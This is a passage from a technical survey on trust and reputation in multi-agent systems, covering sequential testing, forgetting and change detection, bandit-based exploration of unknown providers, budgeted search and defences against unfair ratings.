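By the same reasoning, a trial that ends at the first failure or after n tasks has an average length of (1 − (1 − θ)^n)/θ, where θ is the agent's failure rate, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number*. With a failure rate of 1% and a limit of 50 tasks, the trial lasts 39.5 tasks on average and usually ends without a failure. The truster would have to raise the limit to 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

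Identifying a bad agent from its outcomes can lead to large losses when each failure does great harm. Suppose each good result is worth 10 and a failure costs 2,000. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks loses the truster 10.1 per task on average, but its first 50 tasks usually bring in a profit of 500. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks earns about 8 per task and looks almost the same. If the agent is the bad one, distinguishing the two with 5% error rates takes at least 188 tasks on average, during which it fails about twice.

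A truster that applied the beta score strictly would not hire a newcomer at these stakes. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%, and a newcomer needs 199 successes in a row to score that high. The newcomer would have to earn those successes on tasks where a failure does little harm.

Recording smaller mistakes can shorten the wait. If the bad agent makes a visible minor mistake in 10% of its tasks and the good one in 1%, the truster can tell them apart after about 18 tasks. This works only if the agents that often make minor mistakes are also the ones that cause disasters, which the truster would have to establish from earlier cases.

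### Results that arrive late

The sequential test counts outcomes, but a bad provider keeps working while the truster waits for them. With the 14-day wait in Kerr and Cohen's market, a seller who makes five sales a day completes 70 before the first report arrives.

If that seller cheats on half its orders, the market needs about 6.5 reports to identify it, even when buyers pool what they know. By then it has made about 77 sales, nearly all of them during the reputation lag. A perfect test that needed only one report would prevent five or six of those sales, while halving the lag to seven days would prevent 35.

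A market that cannot shorten the wait for reports can limit how many sales a seller may have awaiting them at once. With a limit of 10, the seller above could make at most about 17 sales before the market identified it. But an honest newcomer faces the same limit and could make only 10 sales every two weeks. The market could raise the limit as good reports come in, although a patient cheat could earn the higher limit too. A seller that knows how long reports take can also time its cheating to exploit the delay.

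### Providers whose quality changes

All these counts assume that a provider's success rate stays the same. When it changes, a long record makes the change slower to detect. In the earlier example, a provider's beta score dropped below two thirds only after it had cheated 24 times in a row.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new outcome, the truster multiplies its counts of successes and failures by a number λ between 0 and 1. The total weight of the record then never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.9 the truster remembers the equivalent of about 10 outcomes. A provider with a long clean record scores 11/12, or 0.92, and its score falls below two thirds after four cheats in a row. FIRE fades old ratings similarly, but according to their age instead of the number of later jobs.

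A sliding window is simpler still. It keeps the last few outcomes at full weight and discards the rest. The next table applies the beta formula to windows of three lengths, with two thirds as the lowest acceptable score.

| Outcomes remembered | Consecutive cheats before a provider with a clean window falls below the line | How often a steady 90% provider falls below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | once in about 250 jobs |
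| 20 | 7 | once in about 1,600 jobs |
| 50 | 17 | once in about 1.1 million jobs |

A truster with a short memory reacts quickly when a provider changes, but sometimes mistakes a run of bad luck for a change. One such mistake in every 250 jobs does little damage if the truster only avoids the provider for a while, but if it never deals with that provider again, it will eventually lose most of its good providers.

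Forgetting causes two more problems. A truster that remembers only 10 outcomes can't tell a provider that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, which takes at least 60 outcomes. Bad providers also recover quickly. With λ = 0.9, a provider with only failures on its record needs just 12 good jobs to bring its trust score back above two thirds.

Change detection is meant to avoid choosing one fixed memory. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. It uses the running total from the sequential test, but the truster resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Good work therefore never builds up credit to offset later failures, and a provider with 1,000 successes is as exposed as one with 10.

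With the 50% and 90% rates and a threshold of 2.94, this method raises an alarm about 5 jobs after a good provider's success rate drops to 50%. It also raises a false alarm about once every 93 jobs on a provider that has not changed, which is too often for most purposes. Doubling the threshold reduces false alarms to roughly one in 2,000 jobs but lengthens the delay to about 11 jobs. At that setting, the method has a slightly lower false-alarm rate than the 20-outcome window, and it detects a provider that begins to cheat on every job at the fourth cheat, compared with the seventh for the window.

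The cumulative sum still requires the truster to guess how bad the new behaviour will be. Lygizou and Kalles (2025) argue in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that forgetting at a constant rate has a related problem, because agents change at different times and speeds and no single rate suits them all. They describe an alternative called RaPTaR, which runs on top of an existing trust model. It uses a standard statistical test to check whether the recent outcomes of a group of agents follow a different pattern from earlier ones. It also keeps a record of changes so that it can recognise cycles. In experiments, RaPTaR detects random changes, but they report that its accuracy is still limited.

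### Providers that monitor themselves

In Lygizou and Kalles's own model, providers screen themselves, using a method based on how connections between brain cells strengthen and weaken. A provider keeps a weight w between 0 and 1 for each customer and type of job, and accepts a job if w is at least 0.5. A success raises w by 0.1 × (1 − w), and a failure lowers it by the same amount.

This rule makes an experienced provider slow to notice its own decline. After 16 successes, the weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.91, and a failure at that level lowers it by less than 0.01. The weight would fall below 0.5, and the provider would stop accepting that customer's jobs, only after 18 failures in a row.

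Lygizou and Kalles found another source of harm in the original version. Their trusters ask for perfect work first and lower their standards step by step if nobody accepts. A bad provider had to fail separately at each level before it learned to decline work at that level. If it happened to succeed on its first "OK" job, it needed three failures to learn that it could not do such work reliably.

The 2025 version adds a check that uses only the latest outcome. After every job, the provider looks at how much the truster gained or lost, and classifies itself as bad if the result is zero or worse. It then declines all requests for perfect, good or OK work until a later job turns out well. It can still accept requests for the two lowest grades, which lets it discover that it has recovered.

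A memory that short would produce many mistakes if each outcome were only a success or a failure. In this simulation, each result is a number from −10 to 10, and most providers' results vary by only 1 or 2 points around their average, so a single job is quite informative. A provider that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2 will still get zero or worse on about 31% of its jobs and be wrongly classified as bad each time.

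Lygizou and Kalles compared the new version with the old one and with FIRE in 14 experiments of 500 rounds each, using the same mix of providers as FIRE's original tests.

| Condition | New model compared with FIRE |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Better, except on the first job |
| 2% chance per round that a provider switches to another performance profile | Better, except on the first job |
| 10% chance per round that a provider's average shifts by up to 1 point | Worse on the first job, better on the next few, slightly worse later |
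| Up to 10% of providers replaced each round | Better overall |
| Up to 30% of providers replaced each round | Worse |
| Up to 10% of trusters replaced each round | Better throughout |
| Several kinds of change at once | Better throughout |

When profiles switched, the new version scored about 2 points more per job than the old one. It also beat FIRE, which had handled such switches better than the old version. The new version's rule reacts to the last job, which helps when changes are abrupt. With gradual drift, FIRE has time to adapt and eventually does slightly better.

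Replacing providers is harder on the new model because a new provider has to fail at real jobs to learn what it can't do. When the replacement rate rose from 2% to 10%, the new model lost about 2 points per job and the old one about 4. FIRE lost less than either and was ahead by the time the rate reached 30%. The first-job weakness probably has the same cause, since most first jobs happen while the providers are still inexperienced.

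The simulation assumes that every provider is honest and wants to avoid harming its customers. Trusters don't choose providers, so a provider gains nothing from a high reputation. Lygizou and Kalles argue that tactics such as alternating good and bad behaviour therefore bring no advantage, but a cheat can also accept every job and do all of them badly without needing a reputation. They recognise that a dishonest provider could knowingly take work it will do badly, and they suggest financial penalties, which they have not yet tested. For now the model is a fast way of detecting incompetence in cooperative systems, such as a company's own fleet of devices.

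### How quickly a score settles

Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, propose four criteria for comparing reputation systems, including a measure of speed that doesn't depend on one particular kind of bad agent. They treat each system as a function that takes a provider's current reputation and returns its next one, assuming the provider acts in its own interest. The provider's reputation settles at a fixed point, which is a value that the function leaves unchanged.

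The convergence criterion is the slope of the function at the fixed point, which is the share of a small error that remains after one more interaction. Removing 90% of the error takes 22 interactions if the slope is 0.9, but only one if it is 0.1. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, the score moves away from the fixed point and may never settle.

The accuracy criterion covers larger errors. It measures how far a provider's reputation still is from the fixed point after one interaction, averaged over all possible starting reputations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two criteria are that better providers should end up with better reputations, and that each provider should have only one fixed point, so that its final score does not depend on what others first believed about it.

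Hazard and Singh tested the systems in a simple exchange of favours. Each favour lowers the provider's payoff by between 1 and 12 and raises the receiver's by between 10 and 30. For each starting reputation, they used a computer to search for the provider's most profitable sequence of favours and refusals. The providers differed in patience, measured by how much they valued a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now.

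| System | Slope at the fixed point | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Travos, a beta score that also weighs certainty | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sporas, an early system for online markets | about 0 | 0.3 |
| Estimating the provider's patience directly | below 0.1 | 0.02 |

The beta and Sporas figures assume that a provider's payoff rises in proportion to its reputation. The beta score's slope is 0.9 because Hazard and Singh gave each provider a record of ten outcomes, so one more outcome can shift the average by only about a tenth. With 100 outcomes on record, the slope would be about 0.99.

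Fast convergence doesn't guarantee a useful score. Under the beta score, every provider found it most profitable to refuse all favours and use up its reputation, so patient and impatient providers all ended at the bottom of the reputation scale. Under Travos, providers of every kind also settled at the same reputation.

The clear winner estimates how patient the provider is and offers favours only if the provider is patient enough to return them. It works quickly because one decision can reveal a lot about patience. Hazard and Singh note that its designers had this kind of problem in mind, so the test suits it. The winner also relies on providers calculating their own advantage correctly, which incompetent providers don't do. Because the search was so slow, the tests left out the most patient providers, for whom a long-term reputation matters most.

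Hazard and Singh also compare how providers build and use up reputation. They prefer systems in which a provider with a low score recovers quickly and one with an inflated score uses it up slowly. Their preference concerns what a self-interested provider chooses to do with its score. It doesn't conflict with the common advice that trust should be slow to gain and quick to lose, which is about how far a score should fall after a bad act. If a reputation that takes years to build can be exploited all at once, providers have a reason to do so. Their example is Bernard Madoff, who built a strong reputation over a long career and used it to run a Ponzi scheme.

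### When faster learning gives worse results

An agent can reach a decision sooner by also using other agents' ratings. Liang and Shi (2008), in *Analysis of ratings on trust inference in open environments*, tested when this helps. They simulated 300 members of a file-sharing type of network requesting services from one another. In the basic setup, 192 members always gave good service, 48 always gave bad service and 60 gave good service a quarter of the time. Each member remembered eight others and combined its own experience with the average of the ratings it received, giving that average a weight of 0.3.

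Learning was slow even though every rater was honest. Choosing at random would have produced good service 69% of the time. After 4,500 steps, in which each member made over 2,000 requests, the rate of good service was 75% and still rising. The ratings had become about 98% correct much earlier.

Giving ratings more weight made most of the system's measures settle sooner but lowered the share of good services. Liang and Shi recommend a weight of 0.2 to 0.3. Letting members remember 14 others instead of 8 increased the measured benefit by about a fifth, but storing more ratings from others made little difference.

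Even when every rater reported the true quality of every member, the share of good services was only 37.5% with a low weight on ratings and 20.9% with a high one. The ratings directed everyone to the same few good members, who formed a clique that served one another and turned outsiders away. An outsider lowered its opinion of a member that refused it, but new ratings from the clique soon raised that opinion again, and the outsider went back. This effect depends on good members having limited capacity and refusing requests, so it should be much weaker where a popular provider can serve everyone, as many software services can.

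When 30% of raters lied, the number of members who had found a good partner dropped from 300 to 193.

Liang and Shi also tested five ways of combining ratings, including a version of the beta score, against random choice, this time giving ratings a weight of 0.8. When 70% of the members switched between good and bad service every 20 steps, four of the five methods did worse than random choice. The fifth, which gives more weight to raters whose past opinions resemble the truster's own, did only slightly better. A likely reason is that members had often switched to bad service by the time good ratings had made them popular.

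The remedy was to rely less on ratings. With the same unstable members, Liang and Shi cut the weight on ratings from 0.8 to 0.2 and raised the share of lying raters from 20% to 80%. The share of good services still rose significantly, and the plain average and the beta score now beat the more elaborate method. But these members deal with one another often enough to build up direct trust. A truster that hires a provider only once or twice would have little experience of its own to use instead of ratings.

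## How much to try unknown providers

A truster that learns from outcomes has to hire a provider to find out how good it is, and some of those jobs will go badly. Trying more providers leads to more failures now but gives the truster a better chance of finding a good one. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how many jobs the truster has left to assign.

### When a search pays for itself

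Suppose a truster's current provider succeeds on 80% of jobs, and 20 unknown providers offer the same service. Five of them succeed on 50% of jobs, 14 on 80% and one on 90%. The truster doesn't know which is which.

By Wald's formula, rejecting a provider that succeeds half the time takes about 5.2 jobs, so rejecting all five takes 26. They fail 13 of those jobs, while the current provider would have failed about 5. The search therefore causes about 8 extra failures. Trials of the 14 equally good providers add none. The 90% provider then prevents one failure in every ten jobs, so it makes up for the search after about 80 jobs. With the exact count of 6.5 jobs per bad provider, the search causes about 10 extra failures and takes about 100 jobs to make up for.

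Those 80 jobs may start late. Ruling out an 80% provider as the better one takes about 60 jobs, and a truster that tests providers one at a time will go through seven 80% providers on average before it reaches the 90% provider, which takes more than 400 jobs. These jobs bring no more failures than staying with the current provider, but the truster benefits only if it has many more jobs to come. If it stops testing once it has found the better provider, it will have met only half of the bad ones on average, which halves the loss from trying them.

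Searching for a better provider isn't worthwhile if few jobs remain afterward. With 50 jobs left, the better provider prevents 5 failures, fewer than the 8 that the search added. With 500 jobs left, it prevents 50. High turnover has the same effect as a short horizon. If good providers leave the market after 50 jobs on average, the better one will usually be gone before it has prevented as many failures as the search added.

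High stakes alone don't change how much the truster should try unknown providers. If every failure is 100 times as bad, the losses from searching and the losses it prevents both grow 100 times, so the truster still breaks even after 80 jobs. Stakes matter when failures during the search are worse than ordinary ones. Suppose the five bad providers are cheats that keep the payment, and each of their failures is ten times as bad as an honest mistake. The losses from searching then equal 125 ordinary failures, and the truster needs about 1,250 jobs to make them up. Stakes also matter when the truster couldn't recover from a single loss.

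### Bandits and regret

Researchers study this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at a different unknown rate. Here each provider is an arm and each job is a pull. The usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the truster would expect from always hiring the best provider and what it can expect from the providers it hires. Over T jobs,

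regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

where μ* is the best provider's success rate and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the success rates of the providers hired for each job. In the example, a job for the current provider adds 0.1 to regret and a job for a bad provider adds 0.4. A truster that never searches therefore has a regret of 100 after 1,000 jobs.

A greedy truster always hires the provider with the best record so far. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that such a truster's regret generally grows in proportion to the number of jobs, because the best provider can do badly on its first job and never get another. Suppose a truster tries two providers once each, one with a 90% success rate and one with an 80% success rate. There is an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) that the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. Their beta scores are then 1/3 and 2/3, and the worse provider's score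 will almost never fall below 1/3, so about one truster in 12 settles on the worse provider for good.

The simplest remedy is fixed-rate exploration, in which the truster hires a random provider for a set share of jobs and the one that seems best for the rest. The crowdsourcing simulation described earlier uses a share of 15%. The 20 unknown providers in the example succeed 73% of the time on average, 17 points below the best one. Hiring at random for 15% of jobs therefore causes about 2.6 extra failures per 100 jobs, even after the truster knows every provider well. *Online Learning* (2018) notes that regret grows linearly under any constant exploration rate.

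Lowering the rate over time slows the growth of regret. With the schedule in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), regret grows roughly as the number of jobs to the power 2/3, so eight times as many jobs produce only about four times the regret. But providers are still picked for trials at random, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out that these trials don't shift toward better-performing options. A provider that has failed its last ten jobs is therefore as likely to get the next trial as one that has never had a job.

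### Optimism and random draws

A truster can direct its trials better by taking into account how little it knows about each provider. Under optimism, it scores each provider at the top of the plausible range for its success rate. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes this as giving rarely tried arms the benefit of the doubt. A standard version, UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), uses

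score = success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of jobs so far and n is the number that this provider has done. After 100 jobs, a provider with 80 jobs and an 80% success rate scores 0.80 + 0.34 = 1.14. One with 10 jobs and a 60% success rate scores 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, so it gets the next job. If it really is worse, its bonus shrinks with each trial until the truster stops hiring it. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of jobs.

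In Thompson sampling, the truster draws a random success rate from each provider's beta distribution for every job and hires the provider with the highest draw. If the current provider has a long record and a score of 0.8, a newcomer with no record gets the job 20% of the time. After one failure, the newcomer's chance falls to about 4%, and after one success it rises to about 36%. The truster quickly becomes less likely to hire bad providers, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

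Both methods explore heavily when there are many newcomers. UCB1 tries every provider once before it compares any of them. Under Thompson sampling with 20 newcomers, at least one newcomer's draw will beat the current provider's 99% of the time, so the truster hardly uses the current provider at first.

A truster with many providers to choose from may not need to explore deliberately. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that greedy choice produces some exploration by itself when there are many options. The truster's estimate of a disappointing provider soon drops below its estimate of an untried one, so it moves on until it finds a provider that keeps doing well. Greedy choice among a random subset of the options can come close to the best achievable regret. This works if good providers are fairly common and the truster's starting estimate for newcomers isn't too low.

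### The value of information

A more exact approach is to calculate the value of a trial. Information about a newcomer is valuable only if it could change whom the truster hires. Suppose the current provider is known to succeed 80% of the time, and the newcomer's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trial loses 0.3 successes on average (0.8 − 0.5). If the trial revealed the newcomer's true rate, the truster would switch only if that rate was above 0.8. The chance of this is 20%, and switching would gain 0.1 successes per job on average, so the information is worth 0.02 successes per later job. The trial is worthwhile if the truster has more than 15 jobs left afterwards. One job reveals much less than the true rate, so the actual number is higher.

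Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, turned this idea into a method for choosing providers. Their truster can hire several providers at once, and it chooses as follows:

1. It draws many possible sets of provider qualities from its current beliefs.
2. For each set, it works out what every choice of providers would be worth, then averages the results to rank the choices.
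3. It calculates the gain from knowing a choice's true value. If a lower-ranked choice turns out to be better than the current favourite's average, the gain is the difference. If the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up's average, the gain is again the difference. Otherwise the gain is zero.
4. It averages these gains over all the draws, adds the average to the choice's expected value and picks the choice with the highest total.

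With n providers there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so the truster ranks the providers individually and compares only the groups made up of the top one, the top two and so on.

The calculation ignores longer-term plans. Teacy and colleagues estimate that looking even one step ahead with 60 competitors would take about three times as long as their competition allowed. The method also assumes that one trial reveals a provider's quality completely, so it overestimates the value of trials.

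Teacy and colleagues tested it on the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulated market that researchers used for international competitions. Each agent appraises paintings for clients for 100 each and can buy opinions from other agents for 10 each. Agents with more accurate appraisals attract more clients. The researchers added 40 agents that only sold opinions. The standard deviation of their errors was 5 times the painting's value for 15 bad agents, 0.5 times for 20 medium ones and 0.05 times for five good ones. An agent had to explore to find the good ones. Each game lasted 100 steps, and they ran at least 30 games.

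The new method earned over 1.6 times as much as any other strategy, including the winner of the 2006 and 2007 competitions. A version that used the same beliefs and profit estimates but left out the value of information came second to last out of 11. Good estimates of quality therefore led to high earnings only when the method also included the value of learning about unfamiliar agents by trying them.

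However, this market suits exploration because an opinion costs a tenth of the client's fee and the buyer can average it with others, so one bad opinion does little harm. Hiring an unknown provider for a whole job is riskier. In a second experiment, the advantage over the earlier winner was clear when good sellers were rare but disappeared when good sellers were as common as medium ones. The sellers' quality also never changed, and Teacy and colleagues left the study of opponents that change their behaviour to later work.

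### Searching on a fixed budget

A truster with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on information. Güneş, Norman and Tran-Thanh, in *Budget Limited Trust-Aware Decision Making*, simulate a truster with a budget of 300 units. A job costs 3 units, and a report on one provider costs 1. Of the 160 providers, 10 are honest and succeed more than half the time on average, 50 behave randomly and 100 are malicious. Each report is honest and covers about 100 past jobs.

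Even though reports were this cheap and informative, the best strategy for budgets of up to 600 units was to spend only about 10% of the budget on them and then hire the provider that looked best. Buying more reports makes a failed search less likely but leaves less money for jobs, which probably explains this result. Thirty reports on randomly chosen providers have an 88% chance of including at least one honest provider and leave money for 90 jobs. Sixty reports raise the chance to 99% but leave money for only 80 jobs.

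Güneş and colleagues also tested a truster that bought reports and then picked providers at random, favouring those with higher scores. Over 1,000 runs, it did much worse than one that bought reports and always hired the highest scorer, and worse even than a greedy truster that bought no reports. With 150 providers that were not honest, even a small chance of hiring each one added up to many wasted jobs.

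Sen, Ridgway and Ripley (2015) found in *Adaptive Budgeted Bandit Algorithms for Trust Development in a Supply-Chain* that how much to explore also depends on the budget. Their manufacturer has a budget for 50 to 500 jobs and chooses among ten contractors that differ in how quickly they deliver. With small budgets, the best rules explored least, for example by trying each contractor once and then hiring the one that looked best. With larger budgets, a halving rule usually did better. It tries every contractor once, keeps the better half, tries those again and continues until one is left.

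Exploring more was worthwhile when the best contractors were hard to tell apart. In one test, the best contractor took 10 time units on average, four others took 15 and five took 25. The times varied widely at random for all but the best. The rules that explored most did clearly better than the rest at high budgets. A truster with few jobs should settle for a contractor that seems good, because it won't have time to benefit from finding a slightly better one.

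### Exploring more when providers change

A truster that has found a good provider can explore less, but it then learns less about the others. Its old estimates become unreliable if providers change. *Exploration and Exploitation in Adaptive Trust-Based Decision Making in Dynamic Environments* (Hoogendoorn, Jaffry and Treur, 2010) proposes a model that varies the amount of exploration for this reason.

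*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* describes a truster that keeps a short-term trust estimate for each provider, which reacts quickly to new outcomes, and a long-term estimate, which reacts slowly. The truster averages the gap between the two over all providers. If the average is zero, it hires the provider with the highest score. If the average is above zero, it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the providers' scores and the size of the average gap.

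For example, suppose long-term trust keeps 98% of its value after a failure and short-term trust keeps 80%. A provider that starts at 0.9 on both and then fails three times in a row has a long-term score of 0.85 and a short-term score of 0.46, a gap of 0.39. If the other 19 providers haven't changed, the average gap across all 20 is only 0.02, so the truster barely explores more. The method is better at detecting changes across the whole market than at detecting a single provider that turns bad. Chance also causes small gaps, so in practice the truster would need a threshold above zero.

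The larger problem is that a truster gets new outcomes only from providers it hires. If a provider it rejected last year has since improved, both estimates stay low and the gap between them stays at zero. The truster therefore has to try some rejected providers even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Asking before buying

A truster can replace some trials of unknown providers with questions to witnesses. *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2014) presents the SALE POMDP, a method for deciding whom to ask, what to ask and when to stop. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a way of planning when the decision-maker can't see the true state. The truster assigns a probability to each possible combination of provider quality and witness quality. After each answer, it updates these probabilities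 and chooses the action with the best expected result. It can ask a witness about a provider or another witness, buy, or decline to buy.

In one example, a truster faces one provider and two witnesses, and starts with no idea whether any of them is good. It asks the witnesses about each other four times. If every answer is favourable, it asks one of them about the provider and buys if that answer is also favourable. Even then, it is only 63% sure that the provider is good. Two liars would also vouch for each other, so after the first four answers the truster still assigns a 40% chance to both witnesses lying.

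Irissappane and colleagues tested the SALE POMDP on a modified version of the ART testbed, in which a correct decision earned 100, a question about a provider cost 10 and a question about a witness cost 1. In one experiment with ten rounds, most witnesses were honest and two usually lied. Travos and another trust model judged every provider correctly, while the SALE POMDP's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, but the SALE POMDP earned significantly more because it asked fewer expensive questions. When five of nine witnesses lied, the two older models started at only 80% and 90% accuracy, and the SALE POMDP again earned the most. It also came first under all five combinations of question costs tested.

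Planning takes a lot of computation. With two providers, it took 9.6 seconds with two witnesses and 53 minutes with ten. The method also needs advance estimates of how often each type of witness tells the truth. It still worked reasonably well when the estimate was 50% and the actual rate was 40% or 60%.

### Too little exploration and too much

A truster that explores too little can settle on a mediocre provider after one unlucky trial of a better one. Greedy trusters also pass over good newcomers who start with a lower score than a provider they already know, so when established providers leave or decline, the market has nobody with a record to replace them.

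Trusters who explore too much give cheats a steady income. Suppose trusters give 15% of their jobs to unknown providers, half of these providers take the money and deliver nothing, and all other providers are honest. Cheats then receive 7.5% of sales. In Kerr and Cohen's market, an honest seller keeps 25 cents of each dollar as profit, while a cheat keeps the whole dollar. With those margins, cheats would earn about a quarter of all profits.

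This income attracts more cheats, which makes the average newcomer worse and exploration less useful for honest trusters. Optimistic rules are especially vulnerable. Standard bandit theory assumes a fixed set of arms, but a cheat on an open network can keep creating new ones. A truster using UCB1 would try every new name at least once, so a cheat with enough names could take all of the truster's jobs. The truster should therefore limit the total share of jobs that go to newcomers, however many there are, and use screening to choose among them.

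### Why individual trusters explore too little

When trusters share what they learn, the one that tries a new provider risks extra failures, and everyone benefits. Suppose 20 trusters each have 50 jobs left and face the choice in the first example. A truster that searches alone would suffer 8 extra failures to avoid 5, so it stays with its current provider. If one searched and told the rest, together they would avoid 100 failures in exchange for those 8. But each would prefer another to go first, so the search may never happen.

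A market operator could solve this by compensating trusters for failed trials out of a small charge on every job. In the example, the 8 extra failures amount to less than one per 100 jobs. Newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's scheme similarly compensate trusters for taking the risk by offering them discounts.

An operator that can't assign jobs may still influence who gets them by recommending providers. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) studies markets in which an operator sends messages to self-interested agents, who then make their own choices. The messages and the agents' responses together work like a bandit algorithm, so an operator can compare ways of recommending providers by their regret. But trusters will follow a recommendation to try a newcomer only if they expect to benefit themselves.

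Sharing knowledge can also send everyone to the same few providers, as in Liang and Shi's simulation. Trying some unknown providers spreads the work, which is a further benefit when providers have limited capacity.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Average regret is the wrong target when a single failure can do permanent damage. Suppose one way of searching always causes 10 extra failures, while another causes none in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining case. Their average regret is the same, but a truster that could survive only 100 failures should choose the first.

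Future gains also can't compensate a truster that has gone out of business. Suppose one in 100 trials with unknown providers leads to a data leak that would ruin the truster. The 26 trials in the first example would then carry a 23% chance of ruin, and avoiding one failure in every ten jobs couldn't justify that risk. The truster needs to limit the possible damage before it weighs what it could learn from a trial.

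**Small first tasks** reduce the harm from each failed trial. If trial jobs are a tenth of the usual size, the 8 extra failures do about as much harm as 0.8 ordinary ones, and the truster makes up for that harm after about 8 full-sized jobs. Burnett and colleagues model a similar option, in which a truster considers the riskier, more profitable tasks first and chooses a safer one if it trusts nobody enough for those. But small tasks may be scarce. If only one job in ten is small enough, 26 trials take 260 jobs. A provider may also behave well on small tasks and cheat on large ones.

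**Exposure limits** cap the total amount a truster could lose to unproven providers at any one time. A truster that can afford to lose 1,000 might allow five newcomers up to four unfinished jobs each, worth at most 50 per job. It could then raise a newcomer's limit by 20% after each success. An honest newcomer would need 17 successes to qualify for jobs worth 1,000. Doubling the limit each time would take only five successes, but it would let a cheat reach large jobs much sooner.

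**Conservative bandits** limit how much reward exploration can lose in total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies without ever falling more than 10% below its usual revenue. The method first picks the option with the highest plausible success rate. It then adds that option's expected reward to the total so far, using the lowest plausible success rates for both. If the result is still above 90% of the usual revenue, the company tries the option. Otherwise it uses its default strategy.

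In the first example, the default is the current provider, which succeeds on 80% of jobs, so a 10% limit means averaging at least 0.72 successes per job. Each job given to this provider adds 0.08 to the truster's safety margin. A newcomer might fail every time, so a trial could use up 0.72 of that margin. The truster must therefore give nine jobs to its current provider before the first trial, and at first it can try newcomers on only about one job in ten.

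Wu and colleagues prove that the limit adds a roughly fixed amount to regret, so this caution matters less in the long run. The added amount is larger when the limit is stricter. Building up a large reserve before exploring instead multiplies the regret, by about 12 in this example. They also prove that no method can avoid the extra regret entirely. In simulations with five options, their method eventually did nearly as well as ordinary optimism. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that ordinary optimism could fall well below the minimum early on, while the conservative methods stayed above it but had higher regret.

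| Safeguard | What it limits | Cost in speed in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small first tasks | Harm from each failed trial | 26 trials take 260 jobs if one job in ten is small |
| Exposure limit | Loss to unproven providers at any one time | A newcomer needs 17 successes to qualify for the largest jobs |
| Conservative bandit | Total shortfall compared with the current provider | Nine jobs before the first trial, then about one trial in ten jobs |

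Wu and colleagues' main guarantee is about expected rewards, so an unlucky run can still fall below the minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the minimum to the rewards actually received, which suits health care and investment better. This approach still assumes that no single job can lose more than a known amount, so a truster that faces rare disasters also needs an exposure limit.

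An exposure limit must also cover what a provider can access, because the damage a provider can cause may have little to do with the price of the job. A newcomer hired to correct one address in a customer database can leak every record if the truster gives it access to the whole database.

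## Using reports from other agents

Trusters that pool their reports can identify a bad provider much sooner than trusters that learn alone. Suppose 20 trusters each hire the same provider once a week, and it fails half of its jobs. A truster on its own needs about 6.5 jobs to identify it, so the provider keeps its customers for six or seven weeks and fails about 65 jobs in total. If the trusters share every result, they need about 6.5 jobs between them, which takes two or three days, with about three failures. Pooling helps newcomers most. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) points out that buyers who rely only on their own experience have no protection until they have found some sellers they can trust.

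Pooling reports also lets dishonest witnesses change a provider's score. A bad provider with five successes and five failures has a beta score of 0.5, and 20 false reports of success raise it to 0.81. A good provider with nine successes and one failure scores 0.83, and 10 false reports of failure lower that to 0.45. Zhang mentions three men who rated one another highly several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

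False reports delay the truster's verdict even when they don't reverse it. In the sequential test with success rates of 90% and 50%, an honest report on the 50% provider adds 0.51 on average to the evidence against it. If 30% of the reports are false praise, the average falls to 0.18, so the truster needs nearly three times as many reports. Above about 46% false praise, further reports tend to make the truster more confident in the bad provider.

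Designers have tried two main defences against unfair reports. Filtering discards suspicious reports before the truster adds up the rest. Discounting keeps every report but gives less weight to witnesses with a poor record. *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) compares two models of each kind.

### Filtering out suspicious reports

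The beta system gained a majority filter in 2004. The truster first calculates a pooled score for the provider from all the reports. Each witness's ratings of the provider imply a range of plausible success rates, and the truster drops the witness if the pooled score lies at the extreme end of that range. It then recalculates the score from the remaining witnesses and repeats the check until it drops no more witnesses.

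This filter assumes that most witnesses are honest. If most of them lie, the pooled score reflects the lies and the filter drops the honest witnesses. The filter is also strictest with witnesses who have the most experience with the provider. Suppose it drops a witness when the pooled score falls in the lowest 1% of that witness's range. If a witness reports only successes, the filter drops them when the pooled score is below 0.10 for one success, 0.66 for ten, and 0.91 for 50.

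iCLUB, a model from 2011, compares witnesses with the truster instead of with the majority. It sorts witnesses into clusters according to how they rated the provider, and keeps only those in the truster's own cluster. A truster that has hardly dealt with this provider compares ratings of other providers instead, and looks for witnesses who agree with it about all of them. If it finds none, iCLUB falls back on the majority.

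### Discounting witnesses by their record

A discounting model multiplies each witness's reports by the truster's trust in that witness, τ, which lies between 0 and 1. The score becomes

score = (Σ τp + 1) / (Σ τp + Σ τn + 2),

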